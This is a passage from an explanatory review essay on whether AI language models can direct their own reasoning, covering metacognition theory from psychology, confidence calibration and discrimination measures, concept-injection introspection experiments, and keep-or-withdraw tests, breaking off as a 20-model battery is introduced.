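# Whether AI systems lack strategic control over their own reasoning

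## What strategic control of reasoning means

Strategic control of reasoning is the ability to direct one's own thinking while working on a problem, by choosing an approach, deciding how much effort to spend, checking doubtful steps, changing course and stopping. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, mostly under the name metacognition. The idea attracted wider interest in research on AI language models around 2023, according to a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026). Some psychologists and machine learning researchers now complain that these models handle information well but direct their own reasoning badly.

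A student with ninety minutes for a six-question exam has to work out answers, but she also has to decide which question to attempt first, when to give up on a method that isn't working, and whether to spend the last ten minutes checking question two or starting question six. Two students with the same knowledge can get quite different marks because of decisions like these. The complaint about AI is roughly that current models have the knowledge to do well but make such decisions badly.

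### The systems in question

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in everything written so far, produces one more token (a word or a piece of a word), adds that token to the text and runs again. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Since each new token depends on the text so far, a line in the trace such as "this is getting messy, try small cases" can change what the model does next. Like the student's scratch paper, which doesn't record all her thoughts, the trace may leave out part of what produces the model's answer.

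Much of this training uses verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each final answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code. Training then makes traces like those that ended in correct answers more likely. In the simplest version, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model carefully checked a doubtful step or made a lucky guess.

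Developers also use these models to build agents, systems that act over many steps by running code, searching the web or using other tools. The software around the model, called its harness, controls when the model is called, what input it receives and what happens to its output. An agent needs more self-direction than a system that answers one question at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of what this requires: identifying gaps in its own knowledge and determining when to verify something, how much effort a task will take and when the task is finished.

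### Two levels of thinking

Most of this research, on both people and machines, builds on the account of human memory in Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990). It splits thinking into an object level, which works on the problem, and a meta level, which monitors and controls that work. In monitoring, information from the object level updates the meta level's picture of how the work is going. In control, information from the meta level makes the object level start, continue or end an action.

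A student working through an integral is doing object-level thinking. Noticing that the integral gets longer with every line is monitoring, and switching to another method is control. The meta level has a model of the object level, but not the reverse. By contrast, two department chairmen who discuss their departments exchange information, but neither is "meta" to the other.

Control on its own provides no information about how the work is going, so monitoring has to be a separate component, and a system can have either without the other. Nelson and Narens describe both cases. In one, the controller sends commands but gets no feedback. In the other, which they call "spylike", the monitor knows everything about the system but can't change it. For example, a student who moves to the next exam question every fifteen minutes, whatever the state of her answer, has control without monitoring. Another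 student may know by minute ten that her method is hopeless but fill three more pages with it, in which case she is monitoring her work without controlling it. Both students may get the same mark, so we can't distinguish the two problems from final scores alone.

The account also includes a rule for stopping. A person who is memorising something sets a target level of mastery, *N*, and keeps judging the level reached so far, *J*. While *J* is below *N*, the person picks a study strategy and continues. When *J* reaches *N*, the person stops. This can go wrong because the judgement is inaccurate, the target is too low, or the person does not follow the rule. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students were told to study each item until they were sure of recalling it, but they later recalled only 49%. The students may have been overconfident, or they may have stopped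 before they felt sure. When a language model stops reasoning too early, the cause is ambiguous in the same way.

Coupling is the degree to which a system's control decisions follow its monitoring. One simple measure, for the decision to check, is

coupling = P(check | unsure) − P(check | sure).

If the student rechecks eight of the ten steps she doubts and one of the ten she trusts, her coupling is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If she rechecks every step or none, it is zero. So a model that double-checks every line is not showing strategic control, however careful it looks. Human coupling is only partial. People spend longer on items they expect to find hard, but Nelson and Narens report that the correlation is far from perfect.

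Strategic control needs more than tight coupling, because the decisions also have to suit the problem and the goal. If a student with two minutes left in an exam rechecks a shaky one-mark answer while a twenty-mark question is still blank, the decision closely follows the student's doubts but is still a bad one.

*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) extends the two-level account from memorising word pairs to reasoning by matching judgements with decisions at each stage. People's early judgement of whether a problem is solvable influences whether they attempt it, give up or get help. How right their first answer feels influences whether they reconsider it. Their confidence as they work influences whether they try another strategy or settle for the current answer.

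Some of these links have experimental support. In one kind of study, people give a quick answer, rate how right it feels, and then get time to reconsider. When the feeling is weak, they think for longer and change their answer more often. So people do use the feeling, but it can be unreliable. Ackerman and Thompson report that answers which come quickly feel right whether or not they are. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People also lower their standards as time passes, eventually giving answers with as little as 20% confidence even when they could say "I don't know". It would be unfair to hold AI models to a standard of self-direction that people do not meet.

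### What strategic control is not

Strategic control is most easily confused with knowledge, because both raise scores. The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld collected more than a hundred videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In *Learning to think mathematically* (1992), he reports that in roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stayed with it no matter what. One pair worked for the full twenty minutes without making progress, and afterwards could not say how their approach would have helped.

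Schoenfeld also recorded a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician started with fewer of the necessary facts than most of the students. He spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem, commented on his progress as he worked, dropped approaches that were not helping, and solved it. Schoenfeld then taught a course in which he kept asking students what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. By the end, students stubbornly stuck to one approach in fewer than 20% of attempts, and they solved more problems.

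This is decent evidence that people can have the knowledge they need and still fail to control how they use it. But it rests on one mathematician and on before-and-after figures from Schoenfeld's own courses, and Schoenfeld grants that solving such problems depends a good deal on luck and prior knowledge. He also summarises a study of seventh graders in which control developed together with an understanding of the particular concepts. Someone who barely understands integrals will have trouble noticing that their attempt at one is going badly. In practice, a lack of knowledge is probably harder to separate from a lack of control than it is in the definitions.

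Strategic control also differs from skill at single steps. A student can get every line of algebra right while using an approach that could never work. Getting an answer right is also a different skill from knowing whether it is right. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, is based on this second distinction, because a model that answers fewer questions correctly but flags its errors accurately is often more useful than one that answers more correctly but flags its errors poorly.

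Strategic control also differs from following instructions. If an exam paper tells a student to check question three by substitution and she does, she has shown that she can check, but not that she knows when checking is worthwhile, because whoever wrote the paper made that decision. A prompt that tells a model to verify its answer works the same way, and so can a harness. *MetaCtrl* (2026), for example, adds a lightweight controller to a reasoning model. At natural breaks in the trace, the controller looks at the reasoning so far and picks one of four actions: let the model continue, push it to be more concise, push it to go almost straight to the solution, or tell it to stop and answer. The combined system has something close to strategic control, but whether the reasoning model has any by itself is a separate question.

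None of this requires consciousness. Ackerman and Thompson describe human monitoring in terms of feelings, but they also compare it to a thermostat, which switches a furnace on and off and presumably feels nothing. Nelson and Narens define monitoring and control by the direction in which information flows. They treat people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument, much as an optics researcher might study a telescope's distortions. Researchers can treat a model's stated confidence the same way. It is useful if it correlates with accuracy, and it matters for control if it changes what the model does next.

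Researchers do not always distinguish these things. Liu and colleagues find no clear definition of metacognition for language models and note that many papers use the word for any reflection on an output followed by a revision. *Agentic Large Language Models* sensibly suggests asking, for each finding, what the model monitors, how researchers know this, and whether the model uses the result to control its later steps.

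### Why some researchers think AI struggles with it

Eleven psychologists and computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, argue in a *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* opinion article that current AI lacks strategic control over its reasoning. The article, *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), starts with human wisdom, which it treats as a set of strategies for problems that calculation cannot settle. Object-level strategies produce candidate solutions. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by seeking the information they need, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking whether the result is plausible. In one example, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows more" are both reasonable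 rules, and her wisdom lies in seeing which one fits.

Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems "particularly struggle with" what they call perspectival metacognition, which involves recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for other points of view, and adapting to context. People need it most on ill-structured problems, which have unclear goals, several possible routes and no simple way to check the answer. Johnson and colleagues put monitoring one's memory and checking one's reasoning on well-defined tasks in a different category, so their claim is not mainly about exams.

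Johnson and colleagues also credit models with some rudimentary metacognition. Models can sort mathematics problems by the procedure that solves them. On easier problems they can judge whether a step led in the right direction, and some can use a search process to decide when to stop. But models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they have a poor grasp of their own goals, their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. Johnson and colleagues borrow the phrase "metacognitive myopia" for these failings.

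The article reports no new experiments, and one of its inferences looks weak. Johnson and colleagues say that perspectival metacognition has received less research than object-level strategies, and conclude that it is "therefore" the current weak link. But an ability that few people have studied could still be strong. Existing measurements don't fully support the claim either because, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, tests of machine metacognition mostly measure calibration (how well stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers) and miss the richer abilities they care about.

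### How Google DeepMind defines it

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). The framework would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties, two of which bear directly on strategic control.

Metacognition, in their definition, is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. The knowledge covers the system's limitations, memory, ways of learning and habits. Monitoring includes estimating the chance that an answer is right, noticing errors, judging progress in learning and recalling where information came from. Control means using this knowledge and monitoring to adjust, for example by correcting an error or switching to a better way of learning.

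Executive functions are the abilities that organise thought and action around a goal. Burnell and colleagues list six:

- setting goals and keeping to them
- planning a sequence of actions
- inhibitory control, or holding back a habitual response
- cognitive flexibility, or switching between tasks and ways of thinking
- resolving conflicts between goals, information or responses
- working memory, or manipulating information in the service of a goal

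Strategic control draws on both faculties. The student needs planning to divide up her ninety minutes and monitoring to notice that a method is failing. She then needs inhibitory control to stop using her usual method for integrals, and flexibility to find another. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, noting that some researchers count metacognitive control as an executive function.

Their framework covers what a system can accomplish but not how it does so. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools and harness, and accept the odd consequence that the intelligence credited to a model depends on the software around it. Under that rule, a reasoning model with the *MetaCtrl* controller attached would get credit for the controller's decisions. This is reasonable for choosing a product but less helpful for finding out whether the model directs its own reasoning.

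Burnell and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). They leave propensities, including a system's typical problem-solving strategies, for later work. This is a large omission for strategic control. A student who can check her answers but never does gains nothing from that ability in an exam.

Google's announcement, also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists metacognition and executive functions among the five abilities that most lack good evaluations, and offers $200,000 in prizes for new ones. Its one-line definition of metacognition mentions knowledge and monitoring but not control. The omission may just be for brevity, but it fits a wider pattern of studying monitoring more than control. Ackerman and Thompson said in 2017 that research on people still had to investigate how monitoring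 judgements affect control, and much of the work on language models has also focused on confidence.

### The argument and three ways to read it

The complaint about AI models can be set out as an argument:

1. Models have the knowledge and the component skills that many problems require.
2. They have usable signals about how their reasoning is going.
3. They do not reliably use those signals to choose an approach, adjust it, check it or stop.
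4. So many of their failures are failures of control.

If the first premise is false for some problem, the failure is ordinary ignorance, as when the student never learned the theorem. If the second is false, the failure is in monitoring, and better control would have no information to act on. The second premise is disputed. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) accepts that large models are reasonably well calibrated in aggregate, but denies that this reflects a model's assessment of its own abilities. Similarly, a student can predict her marks fairly well by knowing which questions everyone finds hard, even if she knows little about her own strengths and weaknesses.

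The most direct way to test the third premise is to keep the model the same and let something outside it make the decision. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) did this with 16 models on tasks that involved each model's weaker subjects, and counted how often a model went ahead on its own and got the answer wrong. The average rate was 0.600. Showing the models their own earlier scores made no significant difference, but an outside system that enforced limits based on those scores lowered the rate to 0.143. This fits the premise, but the measure favors the outside system. Handing a task to a tool or declining it never counts as a failure, so forcing hand-offs lowers the rate almost automatically. The result supports the view that models went ahead when they should have held back. It does not establish that better control would have let them solve more of the problems, which the conclusion in step 4 requires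 for any failure where the model gave a wrong answer but could have reached a right one.

Models now prove major theorems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they cannot direct a long piece of reasoning. The question remains open partly because it is unclear from a finished proof how much of the direction came from the model and how much came from its harness, repeated attempts or people. It also remains open because most problems outside mathematics have no proof checker to catch a bad decision.

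People who accept much of the same evidence can read it in three ways. The first is that models lack strategic control and only produce text that resembles it, perhaps because their basic design is inadequate, as Johnson and colleagues suggest it may be. The second is that models have this control but seldom use it unless a prompt or harness calls for it. The third is that models have it and it is growing, but tests understate it because they use older models or artificial tasks.

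A plain instruction to check or reconsider can help separate the first two readings. If the model then catches errors it would otherwise have missed, without being told where they are, it was already able to check but had not decided to. If it only produces more text with the same mistakes, the absent reading becomes more likely, although poor monitoring would give the same result. Testing the third reading requires comparing older and newer models on the same tasks with the same harness.

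## Whether models can tell when they are right

The argument that AI models lack strategic control depends on the premise that they have usable signals about how their reasoning is going. Most of the evidence on whether they do concerns their confidence in their answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

If a model's confidence is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Confidence discriminates when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other.

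Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives 80% confidence every time. Model B gives 95% confidence on 80 questions and gets 76 of them right. It gives 20% confidence on the other 20 and gets 4 right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, since the share of correct answers at each confidence level matches that level. But model A's confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong, while 16 of model B's 20 errors are among the 20 answers it gave low confidence.

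Suppose model B gave 60% and 50% instead of 95% and 20%. Those numbers would be far from its actual accuracy, but they would separate the likely right answers from the likely wrong ones just as well. Anyone with a record of its past results could correct them by reading "60%" as 95% and "50%" as 20%. No such conversion could separate model A's answers, because it gives the same number for all of them.

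The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(tie).

A score of 1 means every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. Model A scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie. For model B, the right answer comes from the 95% group and the wrong one from the 20% group with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Ties have probability 0.23 and count half, so model B scores 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875.

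AUROC can mislead when researchers compare models of different ability, because a model that is better at the task often gets a higher AUROC even if it is no better at judging itself. Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory, which treats a task as telling two things apart through noise. The measure d′ describes how well someone's answers separate the two things. Meta-d′, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings that separate right from wrong answers as well as the actual ratings do. If a model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, its confidence ratings reflect only half the sensitivity of its answers.

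### What models' confidence tracks

Kadavath and colleagues gave an optimistic early answer in their 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This worked fairly well but carried over only partly to new kinds of task.

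Since then, results have depended heavily on how researchers obtain the confidence. The obvious way is to ask the model for a number, and here the findings clash. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that in four families of open models, stated confidence was moderate for correct answers to factual questions and high for fabrications. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than useless if taken at face value. (Someone who knew this could reverse the scores and get 0.64 to 0.72, so the numbers did carry information.)

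Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found nearly the opposite. On 100 trivia questions, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for another. But these models made only nine and eight errors, so a few answers could change the figures a lot. When the researchers asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, stated confidence crossed 80%, in either direction, for between 4% and 9% of the answers. An undated forum report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, also finds that recent frontier models have some ability to assess their confidence, and that this ability varies between factual and reasoning questions. Stated confidence can therefore be very informative, but a good result for one model and set of questions may not hold for others.

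A more basic problem is that a high AUROC does not show what the confidence measures. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing a trace, so that the experiment would test their knowledge and not the quality of their reasoning. Accuracy on a question was the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

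Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chances of being right, and these estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). They then trained each model together with a probe, a simple formula that calculates a prediction from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). On topics left out of the training, the correlation rose to 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from the models' stated estimates and the second from a probe. Some of the information may have been in the activations before training but missing from the stated estimates.

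Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option all the probability. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of about 0.88. If the option it favours is wrong, its accuracy on that question is 0.01.

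On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from specialties left out of training. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine questions, confidence again followed consistency. Confidence also followed consistency more closely on individual questions that were further from anything in the training data.

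Yax and colleagues distinguish between third-person metacognition, which uses a track record, and first-person metacognition, which uses one's own consistency. A student who has taken many calculus tests knows that she tends to lose marks on certain kinds of integral, and her teacher could learn the same thing from her marks. In an unfamiliar subject she has no such record and can only go by whether she wavers between answers. First-person metacognition is less precise, but it was the kind that carried over to new subjects in their experiments.

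Consistency can also fail to reveal an error when a model has learned a false claim as firmly as a true one. Meyer and colleagues measured confidence by generating three more answers to each question and checking whether they agreed. The extra answers unanimously supported four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. People may have the same problem. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence about what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

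This finding does not support conclusions about the best current systems, because the ten models were small and answered without reasoning. A reasoning model can substitute its answer back into the equation, which gives it evidence about the answer that it could not get from the consistency of answers given without reasoning.

### A usable signal in simple tasks

Researchers can also look at a model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token, instead of its words. If a model has to answer A or B, the gap between the two logits shows how strongly it favours one. But a big gap may only mean that the question was easy, or that the model tends to favour A. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) used tests from research on animal perception to find out whether the gap reflects the evidence behind each answer.

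Their main tasks were very simple, such as judging which of two patches in a picture has the higher contrast, so they could control exactly how much evidence each picture contained. They made many pictures at each level of difficulty, varying only details that didn't matter, such as where things were. At every level, larger gaps went with more correct answers, so the gap didn't only reflect difficulty. In predicting whether Qwen 2.5 7B was right on the contrast task, difficulty alone had an AUROC of 0.864 and the gap alone had an AUROC of 0.907.

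A stricter test uses the model's errors. If the model picks the wrong patch even though the difference in contrast is large, some quirk of the picture must have pushed its internal evidence to the wrong side. Because the true difference is large, the evidence probably ended up only just on that side, so a sound confidence signal should be low. As pictures get easier, confidence should therefore rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones, whereas a signal that only tracked easiness would rise on both.

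Kumaran and colleagues found the predicted pattern in three ordinary models and one reasoning model, Gemini Flash 3, with one exception, in which confidence on errors stayed flat. The pattern also appeared when the task was to say which of two cities has more people, even though Qwen answered only 61.8% of those questions correctly. In the contrast task, the gap also predicted when Qwen would withhold an answer.

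With harder visual questions, such as whether a blurred picture contains two equal groups of objects, the gap still helped to predict correctness, but confidence on errors no longer fell as the pictures got clearer. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because nobody knows what evidence the model uses in such tasks, or therefore what pattern a sound signal should produce. That is fair, but it means the best evidence for a sound signal comes from tasks far simpler than those that require strategic control.

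Kumaran and colleagues also cite related work in which stated confidence and the logit gap were separate signals, each with its own influence on what the model did. This may help explain why a model with good internal information can give poor answers when asked how sure it is.

### Observing oneself or reading the question

None of this shows where a model's confidence comes from. The model might be detecting something about its own processing, or it might be estimating its chances of being right from the question, as any informed reader could.

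Access to one's own processing is usually called introspection. Some researchers think that even human introspection is an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

A natural test is whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two such tests with opposite results. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests it had information that the records did not contain. But when Song and colleagues asked models about their linguistic knowledge, for example whether a sentence was grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other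 models.

Song, Lederman and colleagues turn this idea into a definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A process counts as introspection if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their example is a model reasoning about its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. If the model concludes from its strange text that its temperature is high, it may be correct, but anyone else who read the text could have concluded the same.

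### Injecting a thought

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to insert a concept into a model that no one could detect by reading the text, called concept injection. The experimenter first finds the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, then adds it to the model's activations while the model processes an unrelated prompt. In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" on some trials, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On control trials, the experimenter injects nothing.

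Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports that models could sometimes notice an injected concept and name it correctly. The strongest models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best. VentureBeat put their success rate at about 20%, with the injection at the best strength and in the best layer. The models very rarely claimed to detect thoughts on control trials, which makes the 20% rate more meaningful. Lindsey also found that models had some ability to distinguish an earlier internal state from text they had read, and their own output from words someone else had inserted into their responses. He called the capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

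Researchers have also asked models to predict labels based on their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences describing everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a baby that you hate her. For each sentence, they measured the model's activations along a chosen direction and assigned one of two labels depending on whether the value was high or low. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Since the labels came from the model's own activations, the researchers took the model's success as evidence that it can monitor those activations.

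### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that neither experiment shows introspection in a strong sense. They set two conditions.

One requirement is privileged access, which means the model's report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The other is second-order computation. The working state must do more than affect the report; the report must come from a representation *about* that state, such as one that amounts to "my answer was a guess".

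The second condition is harder to grasp. Every output of a language model depends on its activations. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative uses its internal representation of sentiment, but nobody would say it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues compare this to the difference between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. They also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get large enough. This rule could detect injections reliably and would have privileged access, but it would hardly be monitoring anything.

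Singh and colleagues re-tested Ji-An and colleagues' method as a test of privileged access. They suspected that the models were just working out what the labelled sentences had in common, so they shuffled the right-or-wrong labels at random before using them to find a direction in the activations. The resulting direction was arbitrary but still part of the model's internal state, so a model with access to that state could in principle report it. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label. For directions found without labels, they trained a simple classifier on the words' representations before the network had processed them. The classifier matched or beat the models, so the task did not require access to their later processing.

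They got a similar result for a task by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model had to predict how strongly its stored knowledge (e.g. that the capital of France is Paris) would compete with a false claim in the prompt (that it is Rome). A classifier that saw only two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", got between 48% and 57% of the labels right, compared with 42% to 54% for the models.

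These results undercut the claim that success in such tasks proves privileged access. They don't prove that the models lack it, because a model could use privileged access even on a task that can be solved from the input alone.

Concept injection can't be dismissed this way, because the injected concept isn't in the text. Singh and colleagues instead question what the model is detecting. In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that reacts to anything strange would pass. They therefore added a condition called "gaslight", which makes the model's state unusual through ordinary text, without an injection. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and relates everything to it.

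Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could only answer "injection" or "no injection", but they also reported injections on many gaslight trials. When Singh and colleagues added a third possible answer, for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also did reasonably well with two answers and failed with three. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

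Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models in this way, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter the models' activations. They claim that a general sensitivity to oddness explains the results as well as introspection does, but they don't conclude that the models they did test are incapable of introspection.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews a year of work on concept injection and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". One complication is that many models have learned to deny having mental states, so a model may deny an injected thought whatever is happening inside it. Shiller also tested explanations that don't involve introspection, and concluded that they account for much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it. He leaves open whether the most capable models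 are different, but thinks it is up to the researchers with access to them to show that they are.

### The case for introspection

Defenders can accept most of these findings and still reasonably reply that the gaslight test requires a model to identify where a disturbance came from, which is more than noticing its own state. A person can notice that she is anxious without knowing whether coffee or bad news is to blame. Singh and colleagues grant that a genuine monitor could represent what its states contain without knowing how that content got there. Failing the test is therefore evidence against the claim that models detect *injections*, but weaker evidence about whether they monitor themselves at all.

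There is also evidence that models detect more than general oddness. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of a conversation, then asked it about them. The model denied any injection in its written answers, but its intermediate layers contained clear signs that it had detected one. These signs faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

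With the informative prompt, the signal also contained 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up from 0.61. Perfect identification would take about 3.2 bits, but a signal that showed only that something was wrong would contain none. This is good evidence against the objection that the signal is generic noise. The result doesn't meet the second-order condition, because an injected concept of bread could make the word "bread" more likely later without the model representing anything about its own state.

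The shuffled labels are open to a different objection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models have a small, privileged set of internal representations that they can report, adjust and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, it isn't surprising that a model fails to report an arbitrary direction in its activations. People can report that they are hungry but not the combined activity of a thousand randomly chosen neurons, and we don't conclude from this that they can't introspect.

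This reply is good enough to keep the question open, but it relies heavily on models that few people can examine. Lindsey's strongest detection results come from Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues also work at Anthropic. Anthropic could fairly easily run the gaslight test on Claude next. If Claude could reliably separate injected concepts from planted text, it would be much harder to attribute its reports to a sense that something is odd. Meeting the second-order condition would take more, since Singh and colleagues want evidence from inside the network that a separate process represents the model's own states.

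For now, it seems reasonable to believe that some models' reports depend on internal states that a reader could not know about from the text. It is still unclear whether this is introspection in any richer sense.

### What control needs

For most control, any signal that predicts error is enough if it arrives in time for the model to act on it, so this question doesn't have to be settled first.

If models A and B from earlier each had time to recheck 20 of their 100 answers, model B could recheck the 20 it marked as doubtful, 16 of which are wrong. Model A would have to pick at random, and its 20 would include 4 errors on average. Model B's advantage would be the same whether its confidence came from true introspection, a track record on similar questions, or a probe someone else had attached to it.

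Discrimination determines which answers to check first, but calibration is needed to decide when to stop. If a check costs *c*, fixing an error is worth *g*, and checking always fixes an error, then it pays to check an answer with probability *p* of being right whenever

(1 − p) × g > c.

When *g* is ten times *c*, the model should check any answer it is less than 90% confident in. If its confidence is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, but too high for all of them, it will check the least reliable answers first but stop too soon.

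The source of the signal still matters because different sources fail on different questions. A model that relies on its own consistency will recheck the questions it answers inconsistently and skip those it consistently gets wrong. More checking of the same kind won't help much with the skipped questions, which would need an independent check such as a calculation, a search or a second opinion. A model that relies on its track record will do well on familiar material but may do poorly elsewhere, which is a problem because ill-structured problems tend to be unfamiliar.

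Access to its own processing could help a model distinguish an answer it worked out from one it guessed. Two traces might contain the same line, "so the integral equals 4", even though the model calculated the value in one and guessed it in the other. A reader couldn't tell the difference from the text, and neither could a model that judges its work only by rereading it. The logit gaps in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments are a modest example of a signal that might help, since they separated right from wrong answers among equally difficult pictures. But a harness with access to the logits could use them too, so using this signal does not require the model to observe itself.

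A larger gap in the evidence is that nearly all of these confidence measurements concern a complete answer, or the chance of getting one right. A student deciding whether to abandon a method after ten minutes has no answer yet, so she has to judge whether her unfinished attempt is likely to work. A good AUROC on trivia questions is weak evidence that a model can make that judgment.

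## Whether models act on what they know about themselves

A confidence signal improves a model's results only if the model acts on it. In the simplest tests of this, the model makes one decision, such as whether to give an answer or abstain, keep or withdraw it, bet on it, or ask for help. A student makes the same kind of decision when she leaves questions blank in an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers. These decisions are much easier than changing approach halfway through a proof, but researchers can score each one exactly.

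### The withdraw delta

One measure of keep-or-withdraw decisions is the withdraw delta:

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then withdraws 10 of its 20 wrong answers and 4 of its 80 right ones. Its delta is the share of wrong answers it withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew, or 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Its delta would be 0 if it withdrew every answer or none, because neither policy separates wrong answers from right ones.

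The formula is like the one for coupling, but it compares wrong and right answers instead of unsure and sure ones. This makes the delta easier to measure, because it doesn't require measuring the model's confidence, but it also mixes monitoring with control. Model B from the previous section, which gave low confidence to 16 of its 20 wrong answers and only 4 of its 80 right ones, would get 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 by withdrawing all its low-confidence answers. Model A, which was 80% confident about everything, could not expect to score above 0 however it used its confidence. A high delta therefore requires both good monitoring and control that follows it, and a low delta could come from a failure of either.

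A high delta doesn't always improve a model's score. The model with a delta of 0.45 dropped 10 wrong answers but also 4 right ones. If a right answer adds one mark and a wrong answer subtracts one, this raises its score by 6 marks. If wrong answers carry no penalty, its score falls by 4 marks, and it should have kept every answer.

### Twenty models asked to keep or withdraw

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (April 2026), independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli used this measure to compare 20 models. The battery has 524 questions in six groups, with tasks such as learning made-up words and comparing the sizes of numbers. In five of the groups, the model had to say after each answer whether it would keep or withdraw that answer, and whether it would bet on being right.

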